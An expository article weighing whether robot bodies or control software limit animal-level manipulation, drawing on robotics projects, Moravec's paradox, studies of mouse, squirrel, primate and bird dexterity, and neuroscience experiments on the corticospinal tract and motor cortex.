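# Hardware and software as limits on animal-level robot manipulation

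## What it means for hardware or software to be the bottleneck

Manipulation means changing the position or state of an object by touching it, such as by grasping a cup, turning a key or folding a shirt. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, describes an early success in 1961, when Heinrich Ernst at MIT got a computer-controlled arm and hand to stack blocks. Industrial arms have worked in factories for sixty years, and they do well when the same part arrives in the same place every time. With unfamiliar objects in untidy places, robots still do worse than many animals, and researchers disagree about the reason. Some blame the body, because the hands have too few joints, the motors are too weak or too bulky, and the fingers have no sense of touch. Others think the bodies are good enough and blame the programs that control them.

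### How a robot handles an object

*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives the example of a robot arm that has to lift a glass vial. Cameras, one above the table and often another on the wrist, show where the vial is. Encoders on the joint shafts measure how far each joint has turned. Some hands also have tactile sensors, which measure contact, pressure or slip at the surface. The policy, a program that is usually a neural network, uses these readings to choose the robot's next movement. It outputs a target, such as a position for the gripper or a force. A local controller compares that target with the encoder readings and adjusts the current in the motors. The arm moves, the cameras take new pictures, and the loop repeats.

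The layers of this loop run at different speeds. In *ENPIRE* (2026), a project in which two-armed robots practise tasks unattended, the policy issues targets 30 times a second and the joint controllers track them at 100 times a second. The gripper squeezes up to a set force instead of closing to a set width, so a misaligned grasp stalls without breaking anything. Fast local control matters because the force on a finger can rise, and the object can slip, before a large network has processed another image. An image that arrives too late to correct the grasp may still be useful for later training.

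The arm usually ends in a parallel-jaw gripper, which has two fingers that move together and apart. The gripper has one degree of freedom, or one independent way to move. The design dates from the mid-1960s, and Brooks notes that it is still the dominant robot hand. In the survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*, Pei (2026) finds that the leading commercial multi-fingered hands are converging on 20 to 22 independently driven degrees of freedom.

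Engineers used to write the control program by hand, but now they mostly train it. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot in real time, for instance by moving a second copy of its arm. Imitation learning trains a policy to copy recordings of such sessions, typically hundreds of repetitions of one task. Reinforcement learning has the robot attempt the task itself and adjusts the policy towards the actions that scored better. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models, which are networks trained on images and text and then trained further to output robot movements.

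### What "hardware" and "software" can mean

"Hardware" can refer to a robot's body or to its computers. Body hardware includes the arm, the hand, the motors, the gears or tendons that carry the motors' force, and the sensors, since a strong, quick hand may still have no sense of touch. Computing hardware is the chips that run or train the policy, which have no direct effect on how well a finger grips. Shaoshan Liu, in Communications of the ACM's *Why Dexterous Hands Matter for Embodied AI*, treats mechanics, sensing, control and computing as separate lines of progress. For a hand with several cameras and touch sensors, Liu allows about 10 to 20 milliseconds for perception and 1 to 5 for control, which requires roughly 3 to 5 trillion operations a second on board. Liu sees heat, power and steady timing inside a wrist as bigger problems for the chips than peak speed.

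The term "software" is just as imprecise. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) attributes differences in performance between AI systems to compute, data and algorithms. For a robot, the algorithm is the design of the network and the procedure that trains it, and the data are the recordings or trials it learns from. Compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train and run the network. That arithmetic is done on chips, so a problem blamed on software can actually be a hardware limit.

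People on opposite sides of the dispute often mean different things by a hardware or software bottleneck. Karol Hausman of Physical Intelligence, which builds general-purpose robot policies, said in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Training General Robots for Any Task* that roboticists have "been always bottlenecked on intelligence". When the hosts asked what limits the intelligence, much of the answer was about data. Policies cope with new homes only after training on very varied examples, and the internet has no ready supply of robot movements to train on.

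Brooks thinks the problem is that robot hands almost entirely lack the rich sense of touch in human fingertips. His complaint also applies to software. The videos and teleoperation recordings that companies train on contain almost no touch data, and he doubts that a direct mapping from sensor readings to movements is the right thing to learn. Hausman and Brooks therefore both think the right data are missing, though their positions look opposed. They disagree about whether cameras can supply those data. Judging by what it builds, Physical Intelligence is betting that they can.

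Data and body are hard to separate because a robot's recordings contain only what its sensors measured, and even small faults affect them. *Physical AI* points out that if the clocks of the camera and arm disagree by 20 milliseconds, a tool moving at half a metre per second appears a centimetre from where it really was. A policy trained on that recording may learn to react to the wrong moment.

### Testing for a bottleneck

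The bottleneck is the factor whose improvement, with the others held fixed, would raise performance most. The improvement can be hypothetical, since nobody may have made it yet. If P(b, s) is the performance of a robot with body b and software s, then a better body b′ with the same software gains P(b′, s) − P(b, s), and better software s′ on the same body gains P(b, s′) − P(b, s). The bottleneck is whichever of the two, body or software, gives the larger gain when improved.

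Whether hardware or software is the bottleneck can change. In a hypothetical example, a robot screws caps onto vials. In a fraction s of attempts, the policy outputs a movement that would work if the hand carried it out exactly. In a fraction b of attempts, the hand can carry out the movement it receives without slipping or running short of force. If these two conditions are independent, the success rate is b × s.

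| Starting point | Success now | Body better by 0.1 | Software better by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.7, s = 0.4 | 28% | 32% | 35% |
| b = 0.7, s = 0.9 | 63% | 72% | 70% |

At s = 0.4, the software is the bottleneck. If training the policy raises s to 0.9, the body becomes the bottleneck, even though the hand hasn't changed. Both factors matter throughout, but a better hand helps little when the policy rarely uses it well, and helps more as the policy improves.

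Which factor is the bottleneck also depends on the size of the improvement being considered. Suppose a year's budget buys an improvement of either 0.1 in software or 0.3 in the body. Starting from 28%, the robot would reach 35% if the money were spent on software and 40% if it were spent on the body. Perfect software, however, would bring it to 70%, while a perfect body would bring it only to 40%. Software would then be the bottleneck in the long run, even though this year's budget would be better spent on the body. Hausman's test puts a human operator at the controls of the same robot, which amounts to making the software nearly perfect.

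The assumption that b and s are independent also fails for real robots. A soft fingertip is compliant, meaning it yields when pushed, so it absorbs small placement errors without any computation. Movements that used to fail now succeed, and s rises even though only the body changed. A new hand can also lower s, because it changes the camera's view, the reach and the force that a given command produces. A policy trained on the old hand may therefore do worse on a better one. The Shanghai group recommends two comparisons for this reason. Running the same policy unchanged on both bodies measures how well it carries over, and retraining it for each body with the same budget measures how well body and policy work together. Testing only the unchanged policy could make a hand that happens to suit that policy look better in general.

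The monograph also suggests sorting failures by cause, using the example of a robot opening a drawer. If the fingers hide the handle from the camera, the robot lacks information, and another viewpoint or a touch sensor may help. If the robot measures the resistance but cannot reduce its force quickly enough, the problem is in the transmission, the compliance or the controller. If it has the information and could make the right movement but chooses a poor one, it probably needs more training.

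Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes a real case with both kinds of limit. The roboticist Benjie Holson had published a set of household challenges for robots, such as washing a greasy pan and turning a key in a lock. The company trained its existing model further on each task it attempted, in most cases with under nine hours of new data. The resulting policies succeeded 52% of the time on average. A comparison model that had learned from images and text, but had no earlier large-scale training on robot data, never succeeded. The difference on these tasks came from the software. But the robot could not turn a dress shirt the right way out, because its gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve. In the terms of the invented example, b was zero for that task, so no value of s would have helped.

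The company reported these figures itself. Holson told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make the policies fail. He had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensing, but the robots did both with cameras alone, apparently by inferring force from how things bend and squash. At least on those tasks, more data made up for the lack of a force sensor.

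### "Animal-level" as a standard

A claim about bottlenecks also needs a target level of performance. Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022), in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, proposed one called the embodied Turing test. An artificial animal passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of its living counterpart, much as a machine passes Alan Turing's original 1950 test if a human judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's. The task depends on the species, so an artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees.

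The proposal names a specific animal and task, so it is more precise than the phrase "animal-level" alone. It fits the hardware question less well because it allows the artificial animal to exist only in simulation, where a programmer can give it muscles, tendons and paws that no engineer can yet build. A simulated mouse that passed would be good evidence about software but would leave open whether anyone could build the body. Indistinguishability is also an odd target for a useful machine, since a robot that opened nuts twice as fast as a squirrel would fail. It makes more sense to compare robots with animals by whether they achieve the same results with objects, as quickly and reliably as the species does.

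The embodied Turing test is a proposal, not a running benchmark. Zador and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no AI system was close to passing it. They called for standardised challenges and a shared computing platform to run them on, which they compared in scale to a particle accelerator or a large telescope.

### Moravec's paradox

Much writing on this subject starts from an observation in the roboticist Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988). Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but that giving them even "the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement was very hard and perhaps impossible. Moravec's explanation was that the sensory and motor parts of the brain hold the results of about a billion years of selection, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and evolution has had little time to refine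 it. Sensory and motor skills feel easy because they run unconsciously and well, which also makes them hard to rebuild.

Erdil thinks a skill's age alone cannot be the explanation, because communication is also old and computers exchange information much faster than people do. Erdil adds that selection must also have strongly rewarded being better at the skill, and admits that the whole picture is speculative. For instance, extra time to evolve helps only if there was a better design left to find.

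Neither version of the argument suggests that software, rather than hardware, is the bottleneck. Natural selection shaped paws, hands and skin over the same period as the brain areas that control them, so the argument gives as much reason to expect the body to be hard to copy as the control program. Physical Intelligence instead interprets the paradox as a shortage of data. People do not post instructions for moving an arm to clean a greasy pan, because they already know how to do it and cannot quite put it into words.

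The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, objects that nobody has tested the pattern. A test would rate a sample of tasks for difficulty to people and to machines, then plot the results. Many tasks are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is or playing tic-tac-toe, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. AI researchers find these tasks dull or hopeless and talk only about the rest, which are bound to look like a paradox. A forum post, *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, makes the same point and concludes that a task's difficulty for people is probably almost unrelated to its difficulty for machines, rather than inversely related.

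The objection succeeds against the popular slogan that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines. It is weaker against Moravec's own claim, which compared particular skills, and a reply to the forum post defends that narrower claim. But the paradox loses its use for forecasting. Computer vision was a standard example of a hard problem until performance jumped around 2012 and 2013. Manipulation could improve just as suddenly, and Moravec's argument doesn't indicate when, or whether robot hands or their software would have to improve first.

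### The answers on offer

There are four common answers to what the bottleneck is. Hausman argues that it is software, because existing robots can do far more when a person controls them than when their policies do. Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing a humanoid robot, pointed to the body's hardware, telling *The Wall Street Journal*, in a quote reprinted by TechSpot, "You do need an incredible hand." Pei and Liu give versions of a third answer, integration, in which hands, sensors, data and policies constrain one another so closely that improving one helps little until the others improve too. The fourth answer is cost, because for many jobs a person is still cheaper than a robot that could do the work.

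## How primates, squirrels and mice handle objects

Mice, squirrels and primates all eat with their hands, so biologists mostly study their dexterity by watching them handle food. The studies measured different things, and the foods, such as flaxseeds, hazelnuts and zoo fruit, were not equally hard to handle. The studies still describe fairly precisely some actions that a robot would have to match.

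### A mouse eating a seed

A mouse first has to pick up the seed. *The syntactic organization of pasta-eating and the structure of reach movements*, a study of mice with their heads fixed in place, outlines the sequence. The mouse turns towards the food, locates it by smell and reaches out. The upper arm aims the hand, extends it and turns the palm down. The digits shape to fit the food and close on it, then the palm turns up again and the arm brings the food to the mouth. Sobinov and Bensmaia (2021), in *The neural mechanisms of manual dexterity*, put rodents' usual success rate at reaching and grasping at about 40 to 50%, even after extensive training, well below that of primates.

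Mice constantly use their thumbs to hold food, although each thumb is only about half a millimetre long and looks more like a pad than a digit. Barrett, Raineri Tapies and Shepherd (2020), in *Manual dexterity of mice during food-handling involves the thumb*, filmed eight mice at 294 frames a second as they ate flaxseeds. The mice pressed the thumb against the side of the seed in about 54% of grips and pinched the seed between the thumb and the next digit in 19%. The remaining grips were too unclear to classify. Seven other mice ate millet, couscous and black-eyed peas. The smaller the food, the more often they pressed the thumb against its side, and they held the smallest pieces between the two thumbs alone.

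The mice switched about 2.6 times a second between two postures. In one they held the seed nearly still, a little below the mouth, while they chewed. In the other they raised it to the mouth to gnaw and turn it. To change their grip, they bit the seed, moved their hands about a millimetre further apart and closed them again. Each regrip took about 17 milliseconds, measured at half its height, and often came in bursts about 65 milliseconds apart. The mice also rolled seeds through roughly 180 degrees with their thumbs. When a piece of food broke in two, they sometimes held on to both halves and could regrip one without dropping the other.

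Because a regrip is so brief, Barrett and colleagues suspect that the mouse doesn't correct the movement once it has started, though they leave the question open. The angle of the hands varied between regrips, so the mouse may adjust the movement to the seed beforehand. The policy in the *ENPIRE* project sends its robot a new target every 33 milliseconds. At that rate, a robot would have to make most of a regrip on a single command, which is possible if the command describes a whole movement and the fingers are fast enough.

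The mouth makes this much easier because the teeth can hold the seed while both hands let go. A robot with only two grippers has to put an object down to free both at once.

### A squirrel opening a nut

A squirrel opens a hazelnut by gnawing a small hole in the top, inserting its lower or upper incisors and levering until the shell splits cleanly in half, according to *Squirrels Food & Feeding* on the natural history site Wildlife Online. The page also collects timings. A BBC programme gave an average of 22 seconds for red squirrels to open and eat a hazelnut. One squirrel filmed in Cumbria needed about a minute to break into a tough nut, while others at the same place split theirs in ten seconds or less. Luc Wauters and colleagues found that eating one took almost five minutes. Squirrel speed is not yet a usable target for a robot because these figures vary so much. A target would have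 to specify the kind of nut and when timing ends.

The teeth cut the nut while the paws hold and turn it. Barrett and colleagues also filmed two wild grey squirrels eating peanuts. The squirrels held the nut between their thumbs in 56 of 57 grips, and in 52 of those no other digit touched it. They regripped much as the mice did, but they brought the nut to the mouth less often and held it still for longer, about one and a half seconds at a time. In 1998, Ian Whishaw, Justyna Sarna and Sergio Pellis compared how ten rodent species eat. Before the film of the mice, squirrels were the only rodents reported to use the two-thumbed hold.

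Squirrels use their two forepaws for different jobs when they strip a pine cone. *Asymmetry in Food Handling Behavior of a Tree-Dwelling Rodent (Sciurus vulgaris)* (Polo-Cavia, Vázquez and de Miguel, 2015) reports that captive red squirrels stood a cone on its tip and gnawed around the base. They then laid the cone sideways, held the base with one forepaw and turned the tip with the other as they stripped off the scales. The study also examined 893 gnawed cones collected from four sites near Madrid. Most cones with a clear pattern had the marks of right-handed turning at three sites and of left-handed turning at the fourth. One squirrel may have left many of the cones, so these counts may not reflect the proportion of squirrels that favor each paw.

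Squirrels also handle nuts to assess their value. The Scientist's *Behavior Brief* describes experiments in which campus squirrels did this by flicking their heads or pawing the nut.

### Primate grips and tools

In a precision grip, a primate holds a small object between the thumb and a finger. *Object manipulation without hands* (Sugasawa, Webb and Healy, 2021) describes the steps of a primate's grasp. The animal uses sight to plan its reach. It can see both its hand and the object from a distance, so it can adjust the reach if the object moves. After contact, touch provides information about the object's shape and texture, and the sense of the hand's position helps the animal settle on a stable grip.

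Sobinov and Bensmaia report that well before people touch an object, they open the hand to suit its size and spread the fingers to suit its shape. An observer can predict from measurements of the joints which of many objects a person is about to grasp. A few patterns, in which several joints move together, account for most of the variation in hand posture, but the prediction still works well above chance after researchers subtract the 20 largest patterns. The smaller movements are therefore part of the grasp, and a robot hand with only a few independent controls, enough to reproduce the main patterns, would lose some precision.

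The broadest comparison for tools is *Manipulation complexity in primates coevolved with brain size and terrestriality*, by Heldstab, Kosonen and colleagues (2016). They watched 36 primate species handle food in zoos for 112 hours and recorded 962 bouts. They noted whether an animal used one hand or two, whether its hands and digits moved together or separately, and whether it handled one object or two. The resulting categories could be ranked by difficulty, because a species that managed a harder kind of action could nearly always do the easier ones too. Moving the digits separately ranked above moving them together, and handling two objects ranked above handling one with both hands.

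Much tool use ranks near the top of that scale. An ape might hold a fruit in one hand and work on it with a stick in the other. The observers saw captive gorillas use tools at level 7, and field reports place wild chimpanzees at the same level. Long-tailed macaques, which are monkeys, also reached it. Humans eating in a Zurich university cafeteria averaged 5.40, the highest score of any species. The trend among other primates predicted 4.98 for a brain of human size.

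The ladder ranks kinds of coordination, and the observers credited a species with an action once they had seen it twice. They did not score speed or how often attempts failed. A robot could therefore reach level 7 and still take ten minutes to do a task that a gorilla finishes in one minute.

People can also divide the work of using a tool among the fingers of one hand. Sugasawa and colleagues describe how, with chopsticks, the thumb and middle finger provide stability while the index finger opens and closes the sticks. Such skills take practice. Trained pianists can play more than 800 notes a minute with each hand, but Sobinov and Bensmaia point out that even people do not naturally move one finger while keeping the others still.

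### The limbs compared

The human hand has 27 bones and at least 24 degrees of freedom, including three at the wrist. Sobinov and Bensmaia count 41 muscles that move it, about half of them in the forearm. Some muscles have several parts that a person can control semi-independently, which brings the number of actuators to 52.

Primate hands differ most visibly in the thumb. In New World monkeys, such as capuchins, the thumb bends and swings sideways. In Old World monkeys and apes, it also rotates, which turns its pad towards the finger pads. Only humans can press the thumb pad broadly against the finger pads, because the human thumb is relatively long. Even with their less capable thumbs, capuchins also use precision grips, as Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025) note in *Human dexterity and brains evolved hand in hand*.

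Rodent hands have the same general plan as primate hands, but their digits move less independently. The muscles that bend the digits are less separate than in primates, some of the wrist bones have fused, and rats have fewer thumb muscles. Rats have as many muscles for the little finger as primates do, and this is the main finger that moves separately as the hand nears a food pellet.

A flat nail on the thumb may help as well. *Evolution of thumbnails across Rodentia* (Missagia, Feijó and colleagues, 2025) found species with thumbnails in 86% of the 433 rodent genera examined, according to the Field Museum's *Most rodents have thumbnails instead of claws* (2025). Burrowing rodents tend to have a claw on the thumb instead. Guinea pigs have no thumb and generally eat with the mouth alone. The researchers propose that thumbnails helped early rodents handle hard nuts, which is plausible but harder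 to test than the distribution of thumbnails among rodents.

Whiskers may also help, since a rodent handles its food right beside them. Barrett's team tracked the digits and the tip of the snout, so its measurements do not show whether whiskers help position a seed. Smell clearly plays some part, as the mice regularly brought the food under their noses for about 80 milliseconds.

Human dexterity may not come mainly from a more elaborate hand. Apes and monkeys have many of the same hand muscles, and humans have fewer small muscles within the hand than other primates, whose hands also have to support them in trees or on the ground. Sobinov and Bensmaia attribute human skill mainly to better neural control, though they accept that a hand with fewer functions also helps. Similarly, Baker and colleagues found that tool-using primates did not have longer thumbs, on average, than other primates,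 but the tool users could still differ in their joints or muscles.

### Beaks and mandibles

Birds and insects handle objects with bills and mandibles, which Sugasawa and colleagues compare to simple robot grippers. Birds weave nests with their bills. Kenward (2006) reports that New Caledonian crows raised in isolation used twigs as tools and cut other tools out of leaves. Ants prefer to carry a seed by a natural projection that serves as a handle, and they carry more seeds when experimenters attach artificial handles.

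A bird's eyes move with its bill, so its view changes as the bill approaches a target, and the bird can use that change to steer. Crows fitted with an artificial bill extension quickly adjusted their pecks and still picked up food. New Caledonian crows grasp their tools successfully more than 98% of the time. The same 2021 review put robots' success at about 80% in fairly constrained grasping tasks and nearer 50% in dense clutter, but these tasks differed from the crows', and the robot figures are now old.

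These animals show that a robot can be dexterous without fingers, but a standard gripper may not be enough. A bird's two jaws are simple, but it also relies on touch and other body parts. Many skilled birds have dense touch sensors at the tip of the bill, and parrots turn a seed with the tongue, which serves as an extra digit. Feet can hold an object while the bill works on it.

### Abilities side by side

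A dash means that the studies named above did not examine the ability in that group.

| Animal | Grasp | Turning a held object | Independent digits | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | Usually with both hands, often between the thumbs | Rolls seeds about 180 degrees, with help from the mouth | Some, seen when holding two fragments | – |
| Squirrel | Between the thumbs | Revolves a cone with one paw while the other holds it | – | – |
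| Monkeys | Precision grip, even in capuchins | Estimated from models of the hand | Yes, in macaques | Yes, in long-tailed macaques |
| Apes | Thumb rotates towards the fingers | Estimated from models of the hand | Yes | Yes, in chimpanzees and gorillas |
| Humans | Hand takes the object's shape before contact | Yes, within one hand | Yes, improved by training | Yes |
| Birds | With the bill or feet | Parrots use the tongue | Does not apply to the bill | Yes, in New Caledonian crows |

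The closest evidence on tool use in mice comes from rats, which researchers have trained to use a small rake in experiments with food rewards. *Training of Motion Control May Not Improve Tool-Manipulation Ability in Rats* tested whether practice at controlling the rake's motion makes rats better at using it, and suggests that it may not.

### Why an animal may not do something

An animal may never perform an action because it has the wrong limb, lacks the neural control, or has no occasion to try in its way of life. Comparisons between species rarely separate these causes. Tree shrews that root in leaf litter for insects prefer to take food with the mouth, while fruit-eating species use their paws more, according to *Posture Does Not Matter! Paw Usage and Grasping Paw Preference*. Limbs and brains also evolved together. Across 95 living and extinct primates, Baker and colleagues found that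 species with relatively longer thumbs also had larger brains. Because a primate with a better hand also tends to have a different brain, comparing species cannot show which of the two explains its skill.

Comparisons within a species separate hardware from software better than comparisons between species, because the bodies are nearly the same. Tamura (2011), in *Population differences and learning effects in walnut feeding technique*, gave walnuts to Japanese squirrels from two areas. Every squirrel from the area with wild walnuts used the fast way of opening them, against 8% from the area without. After 50 days of practice, only 14% of the second group had learned it. Among zoo squirrels new to walnuts, all five six-month-olds learned it within two months, as did half of those aged one to two years, but none older than three did. Much of the difference was in the software, and the age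 at which training began mattered a great deal. Zohar and Terkel (1991), in *Acquisition of Pine Cone Stripping Behaviour in Black Rats (Rattus rattus)*, found that adult rats could not learn to strip pine cones, even when they lived with rats that knew how, but pups raised by skilled mothers did learn.

Injuries offer the opposite comparison, since they change the animal's body but not its experience. Apes that have lost digits feed more slowly than intact ones on some foods, as Sugasawa and colleagues report, and chickens with clipped bills forage 80% more slowly, though pain may account for part of that. These cases show that the body matters, but a missing digit takes away both touch and part of the grip, so the injury alone does not show which loss slows the animal.

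## Which parts of the nervous system object handling needs

Losing a digit changes an animal's hand but leaves its brain intact. Neuroscientists can do the reverse by cutting a nerve pathway or switching off part of the brain while the hand stays healthy. These experiments are the closest animal equivalent to changing a robot's software without touching its body. Knowing the route that signals take helps in interpreting the results.

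### From fingertip to muscle

About 17,000 nerve fibres carry touch signals from the palm side of a human hand. Sobinov and Bensmaia describe four types. Roughly, one responds to how deeply something presses the skin, one to how fast it presses, one to vibration, and the fourth probably to stretch. About 3,900 sensors in the muscles track the hand's posture and movement, and about half as many in the tendons measure force. All these signals pass through the brainstem and the thalamus, a relay in the middle of the brain, to the touch area of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer.

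Visual signals travel forward from the visual cortex to the parietal cortex, where two regions matter most for handling. One helps plan where the arm should go, and the other works out how the hand should shape itself to the object. If experimenters temporarily switch off the second region, the arm still reaches the right place, but the hand no longer shapes itself to the object on the way. Both regions send signals to the premotor cortex, which refines the plan and passes it to the motor cortex.

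The motor cortex sends commands down the corticospinal tract, a bundle of nerve fibres that runs to the spinal cord. Most of these fibres end on intermediate cells, which excite the motor neurons that make muscles contract. In some primates, other fibres connect directly to the motor neurons. Two pathways from the brainstem also reach the spinal cord. One mainly controls posture and the trunk, and the other mainly controls the limbs.

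The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, compares commands with signals from the body and adjusts the timing and size of movements. People with damage to it can still move, but their movements are clumsy and badly timed. The striatum, deep in the brain, helps learn and produce practised sequences.

The loop is slow compared with electronics. In an adult, a signal takes roughly 15 to 20 milliseconds to travel between hand and brain. A hand muscle resists a sudden stretch after about 30 milliseconds if the signal goes only to the spinal cord and back, and after about 50 to 60 milliseconds if it passes through the cortex. When an object starts to slip, the grip tightens after about 70 milliseconds, before the person is aware of the slip. Using vision to redirect a reach takes roughly 100 to 200 milliseconds.

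People partly make up for these delays by acting in advance. They typically grip an object 10 to 40% harder than necessary to keep it from slipping. With numb fingers, they lose this fine adjustment and either drop things or squeeze too hard. The joint controllers in the *ENPIRE* project act every 10 milliseconds, so slow reactions alone are unlikely to explain why robots handle objects less well than people.

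### How the loop differs among species

Primates devote a great deal of cortex to the hand. The human hand makes up 0.6% of the body's weight, but more than 20% of the primary motor cortex controls it, and a similar share of the primary touch cortex receives its signals. Mice and rats often handle food without looking at it, and researchers have not found clear rodent counterparts to the parietal regions that guide a primate's hand. Newborn mice have direct connections from cortex to motor neurons but lose them as they grow.

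Squirrels depend more on sight than mice and rats do. In *Comparative studies of diurnal and nocturnal rodents*, Campi and Krubitzer (2010) found that grey squirrels and ground squirrels, which are active by day, have more of their cortex devoted to vision than rats, which are active at night. Squirrels' touch cortex may also be arranged a little more like a primate's. *All rodents are not the same* (Krubitzer, 2011) describes a separate strip in front of the squirrel's main touch area that researchers have named after the primate area for muscle and joint sense. The rat's possible equivalent lies partly inside the main touch area. This evidence is only anatomical, and the experiments that follow used monkeys, mice and rats.

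### Monkeys without a corticospinal tract

In 1968, Don Lawrence and Hans Kuypers published experiments in which they cut the corticospinal tract on both sides in monkeys. Moll (2002) reports in *H.G.J.M. Kuypers 1925-1989* that after recovering, the monkeys could walk, run, climb, jump and grasp branches and pieces of food, but could no longer move their fingers independently. They could not, for instance, use an index finger to get a morsel out of a small well, and this ability never came back.

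Lawrence and Kuypers then also cut one of the brainstem pathways in monkeys that had already lost the corticospinal tract. The results indicated that the pathway nearer the midline controls posture and whole-body movement, while the other lets a limb move separately, especially near the hand or foot. A monkey can therefore close its whole hand on something using the brainstem pathways, but needs the corticospinal tract to use one finger at a time.

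Kuypers and Cobie Brinkman later found a similar division in monkeys whose brain hemispheres they had surgically disconnected. Each hemisphere could guide precise finger movements only in the opposite hand, but could guide reaching and whole-hand grasping on either side.

The monkeys had time to recover, so the 1968 experiments show what the rest of the nervous system can learn to do without the tract. In a healthy monkey, the tract may also contribute to whole-hand grasping. Cutting it removes both the direct and the indirect connections to motor neurons, so the experiments cannot show which of them fine finger control depends on.

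Three other findings suggest that the direct connections matter. Moll notes that infant monkeys have not developed these connections and cannot yet move their fingers independently. Sobinov and Bensmaia compare capuchins with squirrel monkeys, whose hands are very similar. Capuchins have dense connections from the motor cortex to the part of the spinal cord that holds the motor neurons, and they grasp with individual fingers, while squirrel monkeys have sparse connections and do not. The only experiment among the three used mice genetically altered to keep the direct connections into adulthood. These mice succeeded more often at grasping and manipulation than ordinary mice, so the connections probably help, but the altered mice still succeeded much less often than primates.

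### Mice with silenced cortex

Light can switch off part of the brain mid-movement, whereas surgery gives the brain weeks to adapt. In *Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement*, Guo, Graves and colleagues (2015) used mice whose inhibitory brain cells respond to blue light. Shining a laser on a patch of cortex excites these cells, which then quieten their neighbours. The mice, with their heads fixed in place, had learned to reach for a food pellet after a tone, grab it and bring it to the mouth. The laser came on in fewer than one trial in five, so the mice had little chance to learn to compensate.

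When a laser silenced the motor and touch cortex opposite the reaching paw, mice began to reach in only 35 of 459 trials, compared with 3,675 of 3,692 without the laser. Silencing the same area on the other side of the brain made no difference, and neither did silencing frontal cortex. When the laser came on during a reach, the paw froze partway.

In one representative mouse, the paw took between 72 and 170 milliseconds to freeze, and it often went on to the next step of the movement first. Deeper circuits can apparently continue a movement for a fraction of a second after the cortex falls silent. Even 72 milliseconds is about four times as long as one of the mouse regrips described earlier, which fits Barrett and colleagues' suspicion that the animal doesn't correct a regrip midway.

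The mice could still groom with this part of their cortex silenced, and they still moved their paws normally while chewing. Some of the handling a mouse does while eating may therefore depend little on this area. However, the laser silenced only one side, and in at least one trial the other paw helped complete the task.

When the laser turned off, trained mice immediately reached for the pellet. They also reached in 192 of 224 trials with no tone and no pellet. Untrained mice never did. Guo and colleagues conclude that activity in the cortex is enough to trigger the learned movement, although the pattern could be stored elsewhere. The light might also have excited a few light-sensitive cells in the striatum, but its intensity fell more than 225-fold before reaching that depth.

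### Rats that kept a skill without motor cortex

In the same year, Kawai, Markman and colleagues (2015) published *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing a Motor Skill*, whose title seems to mean the opposite. Their rats learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, for a reward. Over months of practice, each rat developed its own elaborate routine to fill the time between presses and repeated it very precisely. The researchers then destroyed the motor cortex on both sides.

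In the slides *Neural circuits underlying motor skill learning and execution*, Ölveczky (2015) reports that motor cortex lesions had a significant effect on only one of 11 rats already trained on a lever task. The rats performed their old routines on the first day back at the lever. Another 11 rats, lesioned before any training, never mastered the task, although 15 intact rats did.

In an early experiment, reported in *Function of the precentral convolution in primates*, Lashley trained two capuchin monkeys to open several kinds of latch box, then destroyed the motor cortex on both sides. After recovering from the operation, the monkeys could still open the boxes. Two animals are thin evidence, but the result fits the idea that an animal can remember what to do after losing its finest control.

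### Why the two rodent results differ

Part of the answer is that the tasks differ. A rat can press a lever in many ways, and Kawai and colleagues deliberately chose a task that needed no dexterity. A mouse reaching for a pellet has to bring its paw to an exact place and close it there. Guo and colleagues point out that the one impaired rat in the lever experiment had, unusually, made precise movements to the lever. *The role of motor cortex in the acquisition and production of learned motor sequences* (Kawai, 2014) reports a more direct test, in which rats trained to make spatially precise movements with a joystick did get worse after motor cortex lesions.

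The methods also differ in timing. Circuits that normally receive a steady signal from the cortex may fail when it suddenly stops, yet work again after several days without it. But sudden silencing does not always disrupt a practised movement. In *Disengagement of motor cortex from movement control during long-term learning*, Hwang, Dahlen and colleagues trained mice for months on a forelimb task and silenced the motor cortex with light at different stages. Silencing impaired the movements early and midway through training but not late, so long practice made the motor cortex unnecessary for at least that task.

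A third difference is how much the movement has to vary. Mizes, Lindsey and colleagues (2024), in *The role of motor cortex in motor sequence execution depends on demands for flexibility*, had rats press three levers in a set order. Six rats practised one order until it was automatic. After motor cortex lesions, five regained their earlier performance within a few days. The sixth had used an oddly contorted posture to reach the levers.

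Seven other rats had to follow lights that showed which lever came next, or repeat from memory an order they had just followed. After the same lesions, their success rate fell to about chance (one in 12) and had not recovered a month later. They could still press a single lever without difficulty, so they had mainly lost the ability to put familiar movements into a new order. When rats practised a fixed order alongside the task with lights, even the fixed order came to depend on the motor cortex.

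The motor cortex seems to train deeper circuits to run a fixed routine on their own. *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum during motor skill learning and execution* supports this explanation. Rats with damage to one part of the striatum failed to learn the two-press task even after 30,000 trials, and learning also required the motor cortex cells that connect to that part.

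On this evidence, a rodent needs its motor cortex to learn a new skill, to aim precisely and to rearrange movements as circumstances change. It doesn't need the cortex for a simple movement that it has practised for months and always performs the same way. Dexterity involves varied objects, so it mostly needs the cortex. An industrial arm repeating one motion is more like the rat repeating a practised lever movement.

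### Counting the neurons

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues have counted the neurons in many mammals' brains by turning the tissue into a uniform liquid, a method called the isotropic fractionator. Earlier researchers usually counted cells in thin slices and multiplied by volume, which is unreliable because neurons are packed more tightly in some places than in others. *Not All Brains Are Made the Same* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) explains the newer method.

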